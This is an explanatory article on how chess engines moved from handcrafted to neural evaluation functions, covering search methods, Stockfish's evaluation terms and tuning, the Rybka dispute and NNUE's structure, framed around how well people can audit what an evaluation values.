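# From handcrafted to learned chess evaluation: what the change shows about auditing learned values

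## What does a chess evaluation function do?

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. Nearly all engines have two main parts, a search and an evaluation function. The search explores possible future moves by both sides. The evaluation function gives each position the search reaches a score for how good it is for one side, without looking at any further moves.

For decades, people wrote the evaluation by hand as a sum of named considerations such as material, pawn structure and king safety. The developers of Stockfish, the open-source engine that now wins most engine championships, call this the classical evaluation. Between 2017 and 2023, neural networks replaced handcrafted evaluations in the strongest engines. A learned evaluation also produces a single number, but computes it using many weights that training has adjusted, and nobody chose those weights to represent anything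 in particular.

### Why a program needs an estimate

Chess programs use an evaluation function because they cannot calculate every line to the end of the game. Chess is finite and has no chance or hidden information, so in every position either one side can force a win or each can force at least a draw. In principle, a machine could find out which by playing every line to its end and working backwards. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes this method and shows that it is infeasible. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that worked through one such line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A table with the right move for every position would need about 10⁴³ entries.

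Faster hardware has not made exhaustive search feasible. Stockfish 18 searches more than 500 million positions per second on the best machines, according to its release notes. At that rate, visiting each of 10⁴³ positions once would take over 10²⁶ years.

The search has to stop in the middle of the game, at positions whose result nobody knows, and the evaluation stands in for that result. Some games, such as Nim, have an exact formula instead. Nim players take matches from piles, and a short calculation on the pile sizes determines whether a position is won or lost. Nobody has found a similar formula for chess, and Shannon thought nobody would.

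### From the leaves to the move

Programmers picture the search as an upside-down tree. The root is the position on the board, the branches are moves, and the leaves are the positions where the search stops. Suppose White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the search stops there. The evaluation gives the nine leaves the following invented numbers, where a positive number favours White.

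| White's move | After Black's first reply | After the second | After the third | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +40 | +30 | +60 | +30 |
| B | −90 | +250 | +180 | −90 |
| C | +10 | −20 | +50 | −20 |

Black moves last and will pick the reply with the lowest number, so move B is worth −90 even though it leads to the two best leaves for White. White compares the three minimums and plays A, which gives the root a value of +30. This procedure is called minimax. Shannon's own illustration has the same structure, with three moves worth +1, −7 and −6, and White chooses the move worth +1. A deeper search alternates between maximum and minimum at each level.

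The value at the root is thus the evaluation of one leaf, passed up the tree. Users see this value on the screen as the score, and it can differ a good deal from the evaluation of the current position itself. A single wrongly evaluated leaf can change the move. If the evaluation had given +200 to the leaf worth −90, B would have been valued at +180, and White would have chosen B, which leads to a poor position.

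Shannon noted that an evaluation function makes sense only in quiet positions, which is still true of handcrafted evaluations. If the search stops just after White's queen captures Black's, White appears to be a queen ahead, even though Black is about to recapture. Engines therefore run a quiescence search, which follows captures to their end, before they apply the evaluation. Shannon left forks, discovered checks and similar tactics to the search and wanted the evaluation to cover longer-lasting advantages. An evaluation that overlooks a fork is thus not necessarily faulty, because the search may be meant to find it.

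### Centipawns and Elo

The numbers in the table are centipawns. A centipawn was originally one hundredth of a pawn, so +30 meant an advantage of three tenths of a pawn. This unit suited evaluations that mostly counted material. Learned evaluations follow material much less closely, so the Stockfish developers have tied the unit to results, according to their FAQ. An evaluation of 100 centipawns now means a 50% chance of winning, while zero means equal chances for both sides and an almost certain draw. These percentages come from fast games that Stockfish plays against itself and do not apply to games between people.

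The scale also changes between versions of Stockfish. On 1 September 2026 the developers refitted it to about 109 million positions, and an advantage of 78 centipawns on the old scale became roughly 100 on the new one. These figures come from the commit message, the note attached to the code change. Next Chess Move, a website that tests Stockfish's development versions, reproduces it in *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026). Anyone who compares scores from two versions has to convert them to the same scale first.

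Centipawns describe positions, and Elo describes players. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts the average score between the players, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. In the usual formula, player A's expected score against player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 100 points gives about 0.64. In an example from the Stockfish FAQ, an engine wins a match convincingly, with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, but scores only 58.5%, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 points. Top engines draw so often that their ratings bunch together, and Stockfish's developers need tens of thousands of games to measure a small difference. They run these games on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers used to test proposed changes to Stockfish.

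An Elo figure depends on the time limit, the opponents and the starting positions. It also rates the whole engine, search and evaluation together. Developers can infer from a five-point gain that a change helped on average, but not which positions the engine now scores differently.

### Two kinds of search

Plain minimax evaluates more positions than it needs to. In the table, once we know A is worth +30, the first reply to B rules B out, because Black can hold White to −90 whatever the other two leaves are worth. The first reply to C, at +10, rules out C. Alpha-beta search skips the remaining replies in this way, so it finds the same move by evaluating five leaves instead of nine. The reduction grows with depth. In *Neural Networks for Chess*, Klein (2022) tried both methods on a position with a checkmate in one, searching three half-moves deep, and alpha-beta cut the number of positions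 from 46,828 to 9,050.

Engines also make riskier cuts, dropping moves that merely look unpromising. By its developers' count, Stockfish 15.1 followed only about 1.5 moves per position on average at great depth. Because of these cuts, it sometimes misses short checkmates that plain minimax would find.

An alpha-beta engine calls its evaluation millions of times per second, so every refinement of the evaluation reduces how deep the engine can search. According to Klein, the open-source engine Fruit beat many rivals with a rather simple evaluation because it could search deeper. But a prototype of IBM's Deep Blue lost to the home-computer program Fritz in 1995 despite far greater computing power, and Klein sees its poor evaluation as a major reason.

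Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly goes down the tree from the root, favoring moves that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. At the end of each path it adds a new position, obtains a value for it, and updates the average value of every position on the path. If a position has an average of 0.4 after five visits and the new value is 0.1, the average becomes (5 × 0.4 + 0.1) / 6, or 0.35. When the search ends, engines usually play the move with the most visits. Early versions obtained each new position's value by playing random moves until the game ended. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, took the value from a large neural network, which also suggested moves to try.

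Averaging can reveal that B is a mistake because the search returns more and more often to Black's strongest reply. With equal visits, the three leaves under B average +113, against +43 for A, so B looks better. But if eight of ten visits go to the leaf worth −90, and one to each of the others, B's average drops to −29.

Stockfish examined about a thousand times as many positions per second as AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported 70 million for Stockfish and 80 thousand for AlphaZero. The later paper *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported 60 million and 60 thousand for a later set of matches.

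The 2017 paper also argues that a neural network can represent more than a weighted sum can, but may make odd mistakes in individual positions. Averaging lets such mistakes cancel, whereas minimax carries the largest of them up to the root, as it did with the wrong +200 above. This is a good reason to expect trouble from a network under alpha-beta search, and in 2017 no program of that kind could compete with the fast handcrafted evaluations, but it did not rule out the combination. Stockfish has used it since 2020, with a network small enough to run in under a microsecond on an ordinary processor. Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method, uses much larger networks and needs graphics processors to run them well.

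### From Shannon to Stockfish 19

Shannon's 1950 paper proposed scoring positions with a weighted sum of features, with a queen worth 9 and a pawn worth 1, and using minimax to choose moves from those scores. It also mentioned a program that would adjust its own weights according to the results of its games, though Shannon did not consider the known methods practical. In 1997 Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by the machine's builders, lists a complex evaluation function among the reasons for its success, along with custom chips and a massively parallel search. Stockfish, released in 2008, also combined a weighted sum of features with minimax search.

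AlphaZero broke with that design in December 2017. It started from random play, with no chess knowledge except the rules, and lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish 8. The type of network that Stockfish uses, the efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), came instead from shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, where Yu Nasu introduced it in 2018. It is fast because one move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can reuse most of the previous calculation. The Stockfish developers adopted it on 6 August 2020 and at first kept the handcrafted evaluation alongside it.

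Stockfish's developers deleted the handcrafted evaluation in July 2023. Soszynski's forum post, in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, gives the date as the 11th. By then the evaluation made up about a quarter of the engine's code, and the engine used it only when a large material difference had nearly decided the game. The commit message, which Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces, calls it probably the best of its class but unimportant for playing strength. The developers had also hoped that the old code might supply inputs to the network, but this did not happen. Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first official version without the handcrafted evaluation, and the Stockfish announcement described a fully neural approach. The current release, Stockfish 19 of September 2026, also takes this approach.

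### The aim and the estimate

None of this changed the engines' aim, which is to checkmate the opponent. The rules of chess fix that aim and determine whether a finished game is a win, a draw or a loss. Silver and colleagues write z for the result of a game under the rules (+1, 0 or −1) and v for the network's estimate of z partway through the game.

A handcrafted evaluation estimates the same thing less directly. It scores features such as mobility and a healthy pawn structure, which earn nothing under the rules but have tended to go together with winning. Shannon wrote that such principles have only statistical validity and that each probably has counterexamples.

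Klein describes a 2008 game in which an engine with a sound aim lost because its estimate of the position was wrong. The engine, Rybka, playing White against the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, had more material in a completely blocked position and could have drawn by repetition. Because its evaluation counted the material as an advantage, Rybka avoided the draw, eventually opened the position with a bad move, and lost.

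People can compare the estimate with the truth in a few positions. For endgames with up to six or seven pieces, programmers have worked backwards from every possible ending and stored the exact results in tablebases. For other positions, the main evidence is the outcome of games, which tests the evaluation only in combination with a search.

### What an auditor wants to know

Auditing an evaluation means examining what it values, and an auditor would like to do four things. The most basic is to read the evaluation, which means finding out which features of a position raise the number and by how much. The second is to explain individual scores, such as why one position scores +30 and a similar one −20. The third is to predict failures by naming in advance the kinds of position the evaluation will misjudge, as Rybka's misjudged the blocked position. The fourth is to correct a failure after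 finding one, and to check that the correction worked without doing damage elsewhere.

Watching an engine's moves is a poor substitute for any of these. In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue played the quiet bishop move 37.Be4, where most programs of the time would have gone after a pawn with 37.Qb6. Kasparov suspected that a human had intervened, a charge he later withdrew. Klein gave the position to Rebel 8.0, a program from 1996, on a modern computer. Rebel first chose 37.Qb6, then switched to 37.Be4 after a few hours. Only the depth of its search had changed, not its evaluation function, so an observer could not have inferred what the program valued from either move alone.

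Kasparov's team had studied another strange move, 44...Rd1 in the first game, and concluded that Deep Blue must have calculated a checkmate twenty or more moves ahead. According to Hsu, one of the machine's builders, a bug caused the move.

Access to the program helps, but it has limits. Shannon remarked that the designer of a chess program can in principle calculate every move it will make, but that in practice this would take far too long. Even when the formula fits on one page, explaining a score afterward is easier than predicting where the engine will go wrong.

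## How did people read and correct the handcrafted evaluation?

Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation consisted of many hundreds of numbers and the rules for applying them, most with a name and a short comment. Debian, a Linux distribution, still hosts the source code of Stockfish 12, from 2020. Anyone who reads a little C++ can see there that the program gave 48 units for a rook on an open file in the middlegame and 27 in the endgame, on a scale where an endgame pawn was worth 208.

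### The formula

Nearly every weight came as a pair because a feature can matter early in the game and hardly at all later. A bishop that sees both central squares of a long diagonal earned 45 units in the middlegame and nothing in the endgame. The program added up the two columns separately and then blended them. If wᵢ and bᵢ are the amounts of feature i that White and Black have, and mᵢ and eᵢ are its two weights, then

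MG = Σ mᵢ (wᵢ − bᵢ)

EG = Σ eᵢ (wᵢ − bᵢ)

evaluation = p × MG + (1 − p) × s × EG

The phase p is 1 when nearly all the pieces other than pawns are on the board and falls to 0 as they are captured. The factor s shrinks the endgame score in positions that are hard to win. For example, s is 18/64 when each side has only a bishop and pawns, the bishops are on opposite colours, and the stronger side has no passed pawn (a pawn that no enemy pawn can block or capture on its way to promotion). An advantage of three pawns then counts for less than one pawn.

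The actual code departed from this formula in several places. For some combinations of pieces, such as certain endings with very few pieces, it called a special function instead of computing the sum. When material and pawn structure already gave one side a large lead, it left out most of the other terms to save time. It took mobility scores from a table, which gave a knight −62 middlegame units if it had no useful squares and +33 if it had eight.

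King safety departs furthest from a weighted sum. In a 2022 version of Stockfish's *evaluate.cpp*, the program added up a "king danger" number from a dozen ingredients, such as the number of attackers and the weakly defended squares around the king. It then squared that number and divided it by 4,096 to get the middlegame penalty. A danger of 1,000 gave a penalty of 244 units, and a danger of 2,000 gave 976. Each square from which the enemy could give an unsafe check added 148 to the danger, which raised the penalty by 41 units if the danger was previously 500 and by 150 if it was 2,000. A reader of the code therefore cannot tell how much the 148 adds to the penalty without knowing the rest of the position. The difference in mobility was another ingredient, so mobility entered the score twice, once as its own term and once through king safety.

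The developers also noted beside each ingredient roughly how much playing strength it contributed. They put the rule that lowers the danger when the enemy has no queen at about 24 Elo, and four of the twelve ingredients at about half a point each. A reader could use these notes to see which lines mattered, which the weights alone do not show.

### Thirteen terms for one position

Stockfish could print the terms, in a printout called a trace, for any position except one with a king in check. Sobczyk's (2021) commit message, in *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957*, includes a trace. In the example position, each side has a queen, two rooks, two bishops and a knight, and White has five pawns to Black's six. The table gives White's score minus Black's, in pawns.

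| Term | Middlegame | Endgame | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | −0.73 | −1.55 | Piece values, plus bonuses for the squares they stand on |
| Imbalance | −0.21 | −0.17 | How well each side's set of pieces works together |
| Pawns | +0.16 | +0.25 | Pawn structure |
| Knights | −0.08 | −0.07 | Knight placement, such as protected advanced squares |
| Bishops | −0.17 | −0.26 | Bishop placement |
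| Rooks | +0.04 | 0.00 | Open files, trapped rooks |
| Queens | +0.27 | +0.07 | Exposure of the queens |
| Mobility | +0.83 | +1.10 | Squares the pieces can usefully move to |
| King safety | −0.27 | −0.07 | Danger to the kings |
| Threats | −0.46 | −0.59 | Attacks on enemy pieces |
| Passed | −0.79 | −0.82 | Passed pawns |
| Space | +0.37 | 0.00 | Safe squares in the centre of one's own side |
| Winnable | 0.00 | −0.03 | How easily the side that is ahead can win |
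| Total | −1.03 | −2.14 | |

The rounded middlegame entries add up to −1.04 and the endgame entries to −2.14, so the list is complete apart from rounding. White's main disadvantages in the middlegame column are the passed pawns, the missing pawn and the threats. Black's pawns on b5 and h4 are both passed, and White has none. White's active pieces make up for part of this. If they were no more mobile than Black's, the middlegame total would be about −1.86, not counting any indirect effect through king safety.

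Even here, the names can be misleading. The Material row shows −1.55 in the endgame column, although White is down only one pawn, which is worth exactly 1.00 there by definition. The other 0.55 comes from the squares on which the pieces stand, because the code adds bonuses for those squares to the piece values before it prints the row. Someone who took the name literally would overestimate White's material deficit by more than half.

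The trace then lists a classical evaluation of −1.00, which is closer to zero than either total. A blend of −1.03 and −2.14 has to lie between them, so something must change the value after the sum. Tempo, a small bonus for the side to move, might have explained the difference, but Nicolet (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210519-1834*, had removed it a month earlier, after 20,000 games with the purely classical evaluation showed no effect. Contempt, a setting that makes an engine avoid draws, might also have explained it, but the trace function resets it to zero.

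Rounding accounts for the rest. The 2020 and 2022 versions both rounded the blended score toward zero to a multiple of 16 units, and the version between them almost certainly did too. Apart from pawns, only two knights had left the board, so the middlegame total carried about 98% of the weight. The blended score is about −219 units, or −1.06 pawns, which rounds to −208 units, or exactly −1.00 pawns.

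An outsider can therefore reconstruct the score to the last unit, but the score may still be wrong. The same printout gives the neural network's evaluation of the position as +1.54, so the two evaluations differ on which side was better.

Ordinary users could also investigate strange scores in this way. In the Lichess forum thread *how can stockfish rate a position to be 50 or greater*, one user tried to explain a huge score by linking to the line of code for the function behind the Winnable row. The user estimated that the evaluation would have been about +6.62 without that function, using the Stockfish Evaluation Guide, a web page that recomputes the terms for any position. The user also noted that Stockfish, given enough time, found a forced checkmate in 25 moves. The search may therefore have contributed as much to the score as the suspected function.

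### Correcting the trapped rook

A king that has moved without castling can trap its own rook in the corner. Stockfish had a penalty for this, which in version 12 applied if the rook had at most three useful squares, stood between the king and the nearer edge of the board, and had a pawn of its own side on its file. The penalty doubled if the king could no longer castle.

By January 2020, a developer with the username Vizvezdenec had watched Stockfish lose games in Chess.com's computer championship. In these games, Stockfish exchanged pieces while one of its rooks was trapped and reached lost endgames. Vizvezdenec (2020) explained in *Dev Builds » 20200123-1803* that the remedy was to greatly increase the endgame penalty for a trapped rook, so that it would stay high even with few pieces left.

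The formula shows why a low endgame penalty would encourage the exchanges. Suppose the penalty for a trapped rook is 50 units in the middlegame and 10 in the endgame. With p at 0.9, the penalty is 46. After exchanges have brought p down to 0.2, it is 18, although the rook is still trapped. The exchanges would therefore improve the score by 28 units, and the search might choose them for that reason. Raising the endgame penalty removes this incentive.

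Vizvezdenec then tested the new version against the old one on Fishtest. In fast games, the new version won 1,706, lost 1,588 and drew 5,234. In slower games, it won 11,520, lost 11,130 and drew 66,063, a gain of about 1.5 Elo. Both results met Fishtest's standard, and the change went into Stockfish on 23 January.

This example shows a complete correction, in which people saw a failure on the board, traced it to a named cause and changed a number. But neither test checked whether Stockfish now avoided the exchanges that had lost those games, and Vizvezdenec expected only a partial fix. The patch led another contributor, Malcolm Campbell, to suggest that other terms that seemed to belong to the middlegame might also need a larger endgame value. People can form such a hypothesis only if they can read what the terms are for.

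In Stockfish 12, released that September, the trapped-rook penalty was 55 units in the middlegame and 13 in the endgame. Thirteen units is about a sixteenth of a pawn, which is surprisingly little after a great increase, so either the old value was tiny or a later change reversed most of the increase. The penalty also understates the effect of being trapped, because a trapped rook has few squares and therefore loses mobility points too. In the endgame, a rook with no useful squares scored −78 for mobility, and a rook with seven scored +121. With the penalty doubled to 26, the trapped rook scored 225 units less than the active one, which is more than a pawn, and only 26 of those units came from the term named TrappedRook.

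Next Chess Move's *TrappedRook value and King positional tables* describes an earlier change to the same penalty, committed in December 2019. The rule came up too rarely to measure well, so Alain Savard ran an automatic tuning with castling switched off. More kings then blocked their own rooks, which gave the tuning more data on the penalty. His first values, which included quite different bonuses for a king on c2 and a king on f2, passed the fast test but not the slower one. Another developer tried more neutral values, with a slightly higher penalty for the trapped rook, and these passed both tests.

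Sensible fixes did not always make Stockfish stronger. In 2013 Costalba noticed that when the king was on the first rank, the trapped-rook rule also applied to rooks in front of their own pawns, which are not trapped in the intended sense. He restricted the rule to rooks on the first rank and tested the new version against the old one. In 23,234 games, the new version won 4,317, lost 4,317 and drew 14,600. Costalba accepted the change because it corrected the rule without making Stockfish weaker. Fixes that clearly weakened Stockfish would normally have been left out of the code, so the commit history cannot show how often a more sensible rule did so.

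Developers could also argue about a rule in ordinary chess language before testing it. In *Dev Builds » 20201129-1538*, Lolligerhans (2020) proposed a finer penalty for rooks on closed files, arguing that some closed files are worth more to a rook than others because they may open later. The commit message included a diagram of a pawn chain. The 2022 code has a rule along these lines, with an extra penalty if a pawn of the rook's own color on the file is blocked. A chess player who can't program could judge whether this rule makes sense.

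### Deep Blue's 8,000 features

The builders of Deep Blue had worked in much the same way on a larger scale. Their slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, list two aims for the evaluation, which were to include every term found in chess books and to add terms for every known weakness of chess computers. They built the evaluation into a chip and could not simply edit it afterwards, so they left connections for extra, reprogrammable hardware that could deal with weaknesses discovered later.

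According to Campbell and colleagues, the evaluation grew from about 6,400 features for the 1996 match against Kasparov to more than 8,000 for the 1997 match. The team added some of the new features to fix specific problems they had seen in the 1996 games, and others as a result of training games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. They set most of the weights by hand.

The evaluation had 8,000 features. The team could look up any single weight, but no one could keep them all in mind and predict how they would combine. The team used Benjamin's training games to find faults that nobody had found by reading the evaluation. It is unclear how much these games contributed to the 1997 machine's improvement, because it also had new chips and searched faster.

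### Texel tuning

People chose the evaluation's terms but increasingly used programs to set the weights. The best-known method, named after the chess engine Texel, looks for the weights that best predict the results of games already played. The engine's developer explained it in a 2014 forum discussion, and *Texel's Tuning Method* (Österlund, 2014) gives the details.

Österlund took 64,000 fast games between versions of the engine and extracted about 8.8 million positions. For each position i, let qᵢ be the score in centipawns from White's side after a quiescence search, and let Rᵢ be the result of the game: 1 if White won, 0.5 for a draw and 0 if Black won. A formula much like the one for Elo turns the score into an expected result:

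σ(q) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−K × q / 400))

The error to minimise is the average squared difference between the expected results and the real ones:

error = (1/N) × Σ (Rᵢ − σ(qᵢ))²

Here N is the number of positions, and K scales the engine's scores to fit the results. Österlund calculated K once, as 1.13, and kept it fixed. With that value, a score of +100 means an expected result of about 0.66. The position then adds 0.12 to the sum if White won the game, 0.02 if it was a draw, and 0.43 if White lost.

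The simplest version of the tuning program raises one weight by 1 and recalculates the error. If the error falls, the program keeps the change. Otherwise, it tries lowering the weight by 1. It cycles through all the weights until no single step reduces the error. Texel had about 400 weights, and a run took up to six hours on a 16-core computer. Österlund guessed that CLOP, a tuning program that plays new games to compare settings, would need at least ten years for the same job.

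With this method, Texel gained a total of 99.6 Elo over seven rounds of changes. Österlund had left out positions where the quiescence score differed greatly from the full search score, expecting them to add only noise, but including them produced the largest gain, 39.4 Elo. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Automated Tuning*, Michael Buro had used the underlying technique, logistic regression, to tune an Othello program in 1995, and other chess programmers had proposed it before 2014.

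Some of the fitted weights looked absurd. A white queen on b7 in the middlegame lowered White's score by 128 centipawns, although b7 is often an active square for a queen. Österlund suggested, but had not checked, that the "poisoned pawn" was the reason. A queen that reaches b7 early in the game has usually just captured a pawn there, and the opponent is about to win a pawn back with a rook. The tuning program had no term for this situation, so it assigned the penalty to the closest available term, the queen's square. The penalty makes the evaluation more accurate on average but produces large errors whenever a queen goes to b7 for some other reason.

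Texel also gave White a 200-centipawn bonus for a king on b8, on Black's back rank, in the middlegame. A king rarely gets there with many pieces on the board, so the bonus was presumably fitted to a few unusual games. Another term was supposed to apply only when one side could promote a pawn to a queen and the other could not. That advantage should nearly decide the game, but the fitted bonus was only 157 centipawns.

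Österlund worried most that a feature might correlate with winning without helping to win, in which case an engine that aims for it gains nothing. Gaps in the engine's play also distort the fit. If Texel could not checkmate with a bishop and a knight, its games with that ending would all be drawn, and the tuning would lower the evaluation of an ending that is in fact a win.

A hand-set weight for a queen on b7 is someone's opinion of that square, while the fitted weight describes what tended to happen in Texel's games when a queen stood there, given all the other terms in the formula. Österlund considered it an advantage that the terms no longer had to be independent, since the fit handles overlaps automatically. But the overlaps also make the weights harder to interpret, because adding or removing one term can change the proper value of many others.

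People could still inspect the evaluation, though. Österlund could go through the list, notice that −128 was odd, think of a chess reason for it and propose a separate rule for poisoned pawns. A person who knows chess can do this only if they recognise what each weight applies to.

### Tuning by playing games

Fishtest's tuning runs used a different method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall developed for noisy optimisation problems in general. It changes many weights at once and measures the effect by which side wins, rather than by predicting results from positions.

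In each round the program picks a random direction, up or down, for every weight. It makes one version of the engine with all the weights shifted in the chosen directions and another with all of them shifted the opposite way, and the two versions play a pair of games. If θᵢ is a weight, cᵢ the size of its shift, dᵢ its random direction (+1 or −1) and r the first version's wins minus its losses, the update is

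θᵢ ← θᵢ + a × r × dᵢ / cᵢ

where a sets the step size and usually shrinks over the run. Suppose the first version has a trapped-rook penalty of 58 and the second has 52. If the first version wins, the penalty moves up a little from 55, and every other weight also moves a little in the direction it had in the winning version. Most of these movements have nothing to do with why that version won. Over tens of thousands of games the accidental movements tend to cancel, while a weight that really matters drifts in the right direction. A round costs the same number of games for 5 weights as for 500, which makes the method practical for a large evaluation.

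SPSA never gets a clear signal about a weight that has little influence on the results, so the weight's final value is partly luck. This is why Savard switched castling off for the trapped rook, and it is a likely reason for the different bonuses for the king on c2 and f2. SPSA also tunes for wins by the whole engine. If the search tends to misjudge a certain kind of position, a weight can move to compensate, and its value then reflects the search as much as it reflects chess.

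Some of Stockfish's weights no longer matched their names. Stockfish 12 gave a bonus of 56 units in the middlegame and 34 in the endgame for a knight on an outpost, an advanced square where a pawn protects it and no enemy pawn can attack it. For an outpost knight on the side of the board with few targets, it used a different pair of weights, named BadOutpost. The middlegame value was −7, which fits the name, but the endgame value was +36, slightly more than for a good outpost, although the comment beside the rule still described a reduced bonus.

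By 2022 the developers had rewritten the term and renamed it UncontestedOutpost. The middlegame value was now zero, and the endgame bonus was 10 units for each pawn on that side of the board. The old name had been wrong for a time, which people could see by comparing two lines of code, and the new name described the term more accurately. Even in a handcrafted evaluation, readers have to check the names against the weights.

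### Who wrote the evaluation?

In 2011 investigators used the terms in a chess engine's evaluation to decide where the evaluation had come from. The engine, Rybka, was a commercial program that had dominated computer chess for several years, and its author, Vasik Rajlich, had not published its code. Fabien Letouzey, who wrote the older open-source engine Fruit, and a group of other programmers asked the International Computer Games Association (ICGA) to investigate whether Rajlich had copied from Fruit.

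The ICGA's panel worked from Rybka's machine code. For part of its case, it compared early Rybka with Fruit term by term, checking whether both programs scored a feature, such as a rook on a half-open file, and defined it in the same way. The panel made the same comparison with several other engines to see how much overlap is normal between independent programs. Rybka and Fruit had far more in common than the other pairs, although many of their numerical weights differed. In June 2011 the ICGA stripped Rybka of its world championship titles and banned Rajlich for life. Rajlich denied copying Fruit's code.

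Critics, among them the computer scientist Søren Riis and the chess programmer Ed Schröder, attacked both the method and the verdict. They argued that open files, passed pawns and mobility are common knowledge, and that programmers may learn ideas from a published engine without copying its code. Rybka also represented the board differently from Fruit, so Rajlich could not have pasted in Fruit's evaluation unchanged. The overlap scores also depend on someone's judgement of when two slightly different definitions count as the same term. In 2015 the ethics commission of FIDE, the world chess federation, warned the ICGA over the lifetime ban, but it did not settle whether Rybka was a copy.

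The comparison with other engines answers part of this criticism, because common knowledge should produce a similar overlap in all of them. It does not distinguish copied code from closely imitated ideas, which was the point in dispute. Even so, the evaluation had individual terms that both sides could compare and argue about.

Ten years later, the parties to a similar dispute had much less of this kind to discuss. In February 2021 the German company ChessBase began selling an engine called Fat Fritz 2. The Chess Programming Wiki describes it as a recent development version of Stockfish with minor modifications, and says that its sale prompted the Stockfish team to release Stockfish 13. The main new part was a neural network that ChessBase's side had trained. On 20 July, according to the wiki, the Stockfish team announced a lawsuit against ChessBase over Stockfish's open-source licence, under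 which anyone may sell the program but must pass on the source code and the same rights. The parties settled in 2022.

Nobody needed to compare terms to show that the surrounding program was Stockfish, and such a comparison would have been of little use for the evaluation. Networks of this type all start from the same kind of input, the squares on which the pieces stand, and training produces everything that a programmer would once have written as a term. They differ in their size, their weights and the positions used to train them.

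Stockfish's own network soon had mixed origins too. The Stockfish developers wrote in their July 2021 announcement of Stockfish 14 that they had trained its network on billions of positions evaluated by Leela, combined with billions evaluated by Stockfish. They considered the freedom to combine the two collections essential to their progress. The evidence for these origins is the developers' account and the published data. A panel with only the network's weights would have found no list of terms from which to work them out.

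## How does a learned evaluation arrive at its number?

Stockfish's network starts from a long list of yes-or-no facts about where the pieces stand. Each true fact contributes a set of numbers. The network adds these up, then turns the sums into a score through a few small layers of arithmetic. Anyone can download the weights and repeat the calculation.

The network's sizes have changed many times since 2020, but its design has stayed much the same. The network that Tomasz Sobczyk added on 18 May 2021 is a convenient example because its commit message, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210518-1606* (2021), gives the dimensions.

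### Ones and zeros

Each input to the network stands for a statement such as "White's king is on g1 and a white knight is on f3", and is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks* (Lombardo, 2024) explains why there are so many inputs. Six types of piece in two colours can stand on 64 squares, which gives 768 combinations. Repeating these for each of the 64 squares the king can be on gives 49,152. Sobczyk's network had 45,056, about 8% fewer, because it stored the inputs for the two kings more compactly.

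The copies let training give the same piece different weights depending on where the king is. For example, a black knight on g4 usually matters more when the white king is on g1 than when it is on c1. A board holds at most 32 pieces, so at most 32 of the 45,056 inputs are 1 at any time.

The program encodes every position twice, once from White's side and once from Black's. For Black's view it flips the board and swaps the colours, so both views can use the same weights.

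Some properties of the evaluation can be known from the list of inputs alone, without reading any weights. The list leaves out castling rights and earlier moves, so the network must give the same output for two positions that differ only in whether White may still castle. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005* (2021) describes a change Sobczyk made in August 2021, which mirrors the board in each view so that the king is always on the e- to h-files. This change halved the size of the first layer and guarantees that a position and its left-right mirror image get the same output.

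### The running sum

Each input in the May 2021 network has 512 weights. The first layer starts with 512 fixed values and adds the weights of every input that is 1. The result is a row of 512 sums for each view, which programmers call the accumulator.

Suppose each input had only three weights. White's king is on g1, and the table gives invented weights for a few other pieces in White's view.

| Input | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
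|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| White knight on f3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| White pawn on e4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Black queen on d8 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| White knight on e5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

With the knight on f3, the sums are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4. When White moves the knight to e5, the program subtracts the f3 row and adds the e5 row, which gives 0.7, 1.2 and −0.5. Adding everything up again would give the same result, but the update uses only two rows however many pieces are on the board. In the real network, a quiet move takes 1,024 additions and subtractions per view, while a full calculation with 32 pieces takes 16,384.

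King moves are the exception, because every input in White's view refers to the square of White's king. When that king moves, all the inputs change and the program has to add up White's view from scratch. Black's view needs only the usual small update. The current network still works this way, according to a commit message of 10 June 2026 in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260610-0640* (2026).

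The shortcut works only for the first layer. As a programmer explains in the forum thread *Don't understand NNUE*, the numbers that enter the later layers change drastically with every move, so the program has to recalculate those layers each time. This takes little computation because the later layers that it runs have about 17,000 weights, compared with about 23 million in the first layer.

### The later layers

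The program puts the 512 sums of the side to move ahead of the opponent's 512, and this order encodes whose turn it is. It then clips the sums, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. In the example, 0.7, 1.2 and −0.5 become 0.7, 1 and 0. The next layer computes 16 weighted sums of the 1,024 clipped numbers and clips them too. Another layer turns these 16 into 32, and the last layer combines the 32 into a single number.

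There are eight versions of these later layers, and the program chooses one by the number of pieces on the board, counting kings and pawns. For n pieces, it uses version (n − 1)/4, rounded down, so positions with 29 to 32 pieces use version 7. A capture that reduces the count from 29 to 28 switches the network to a different set of later weights at once, whereas the handcrafted evaluation moved gradually from middlegame to endgame weights.

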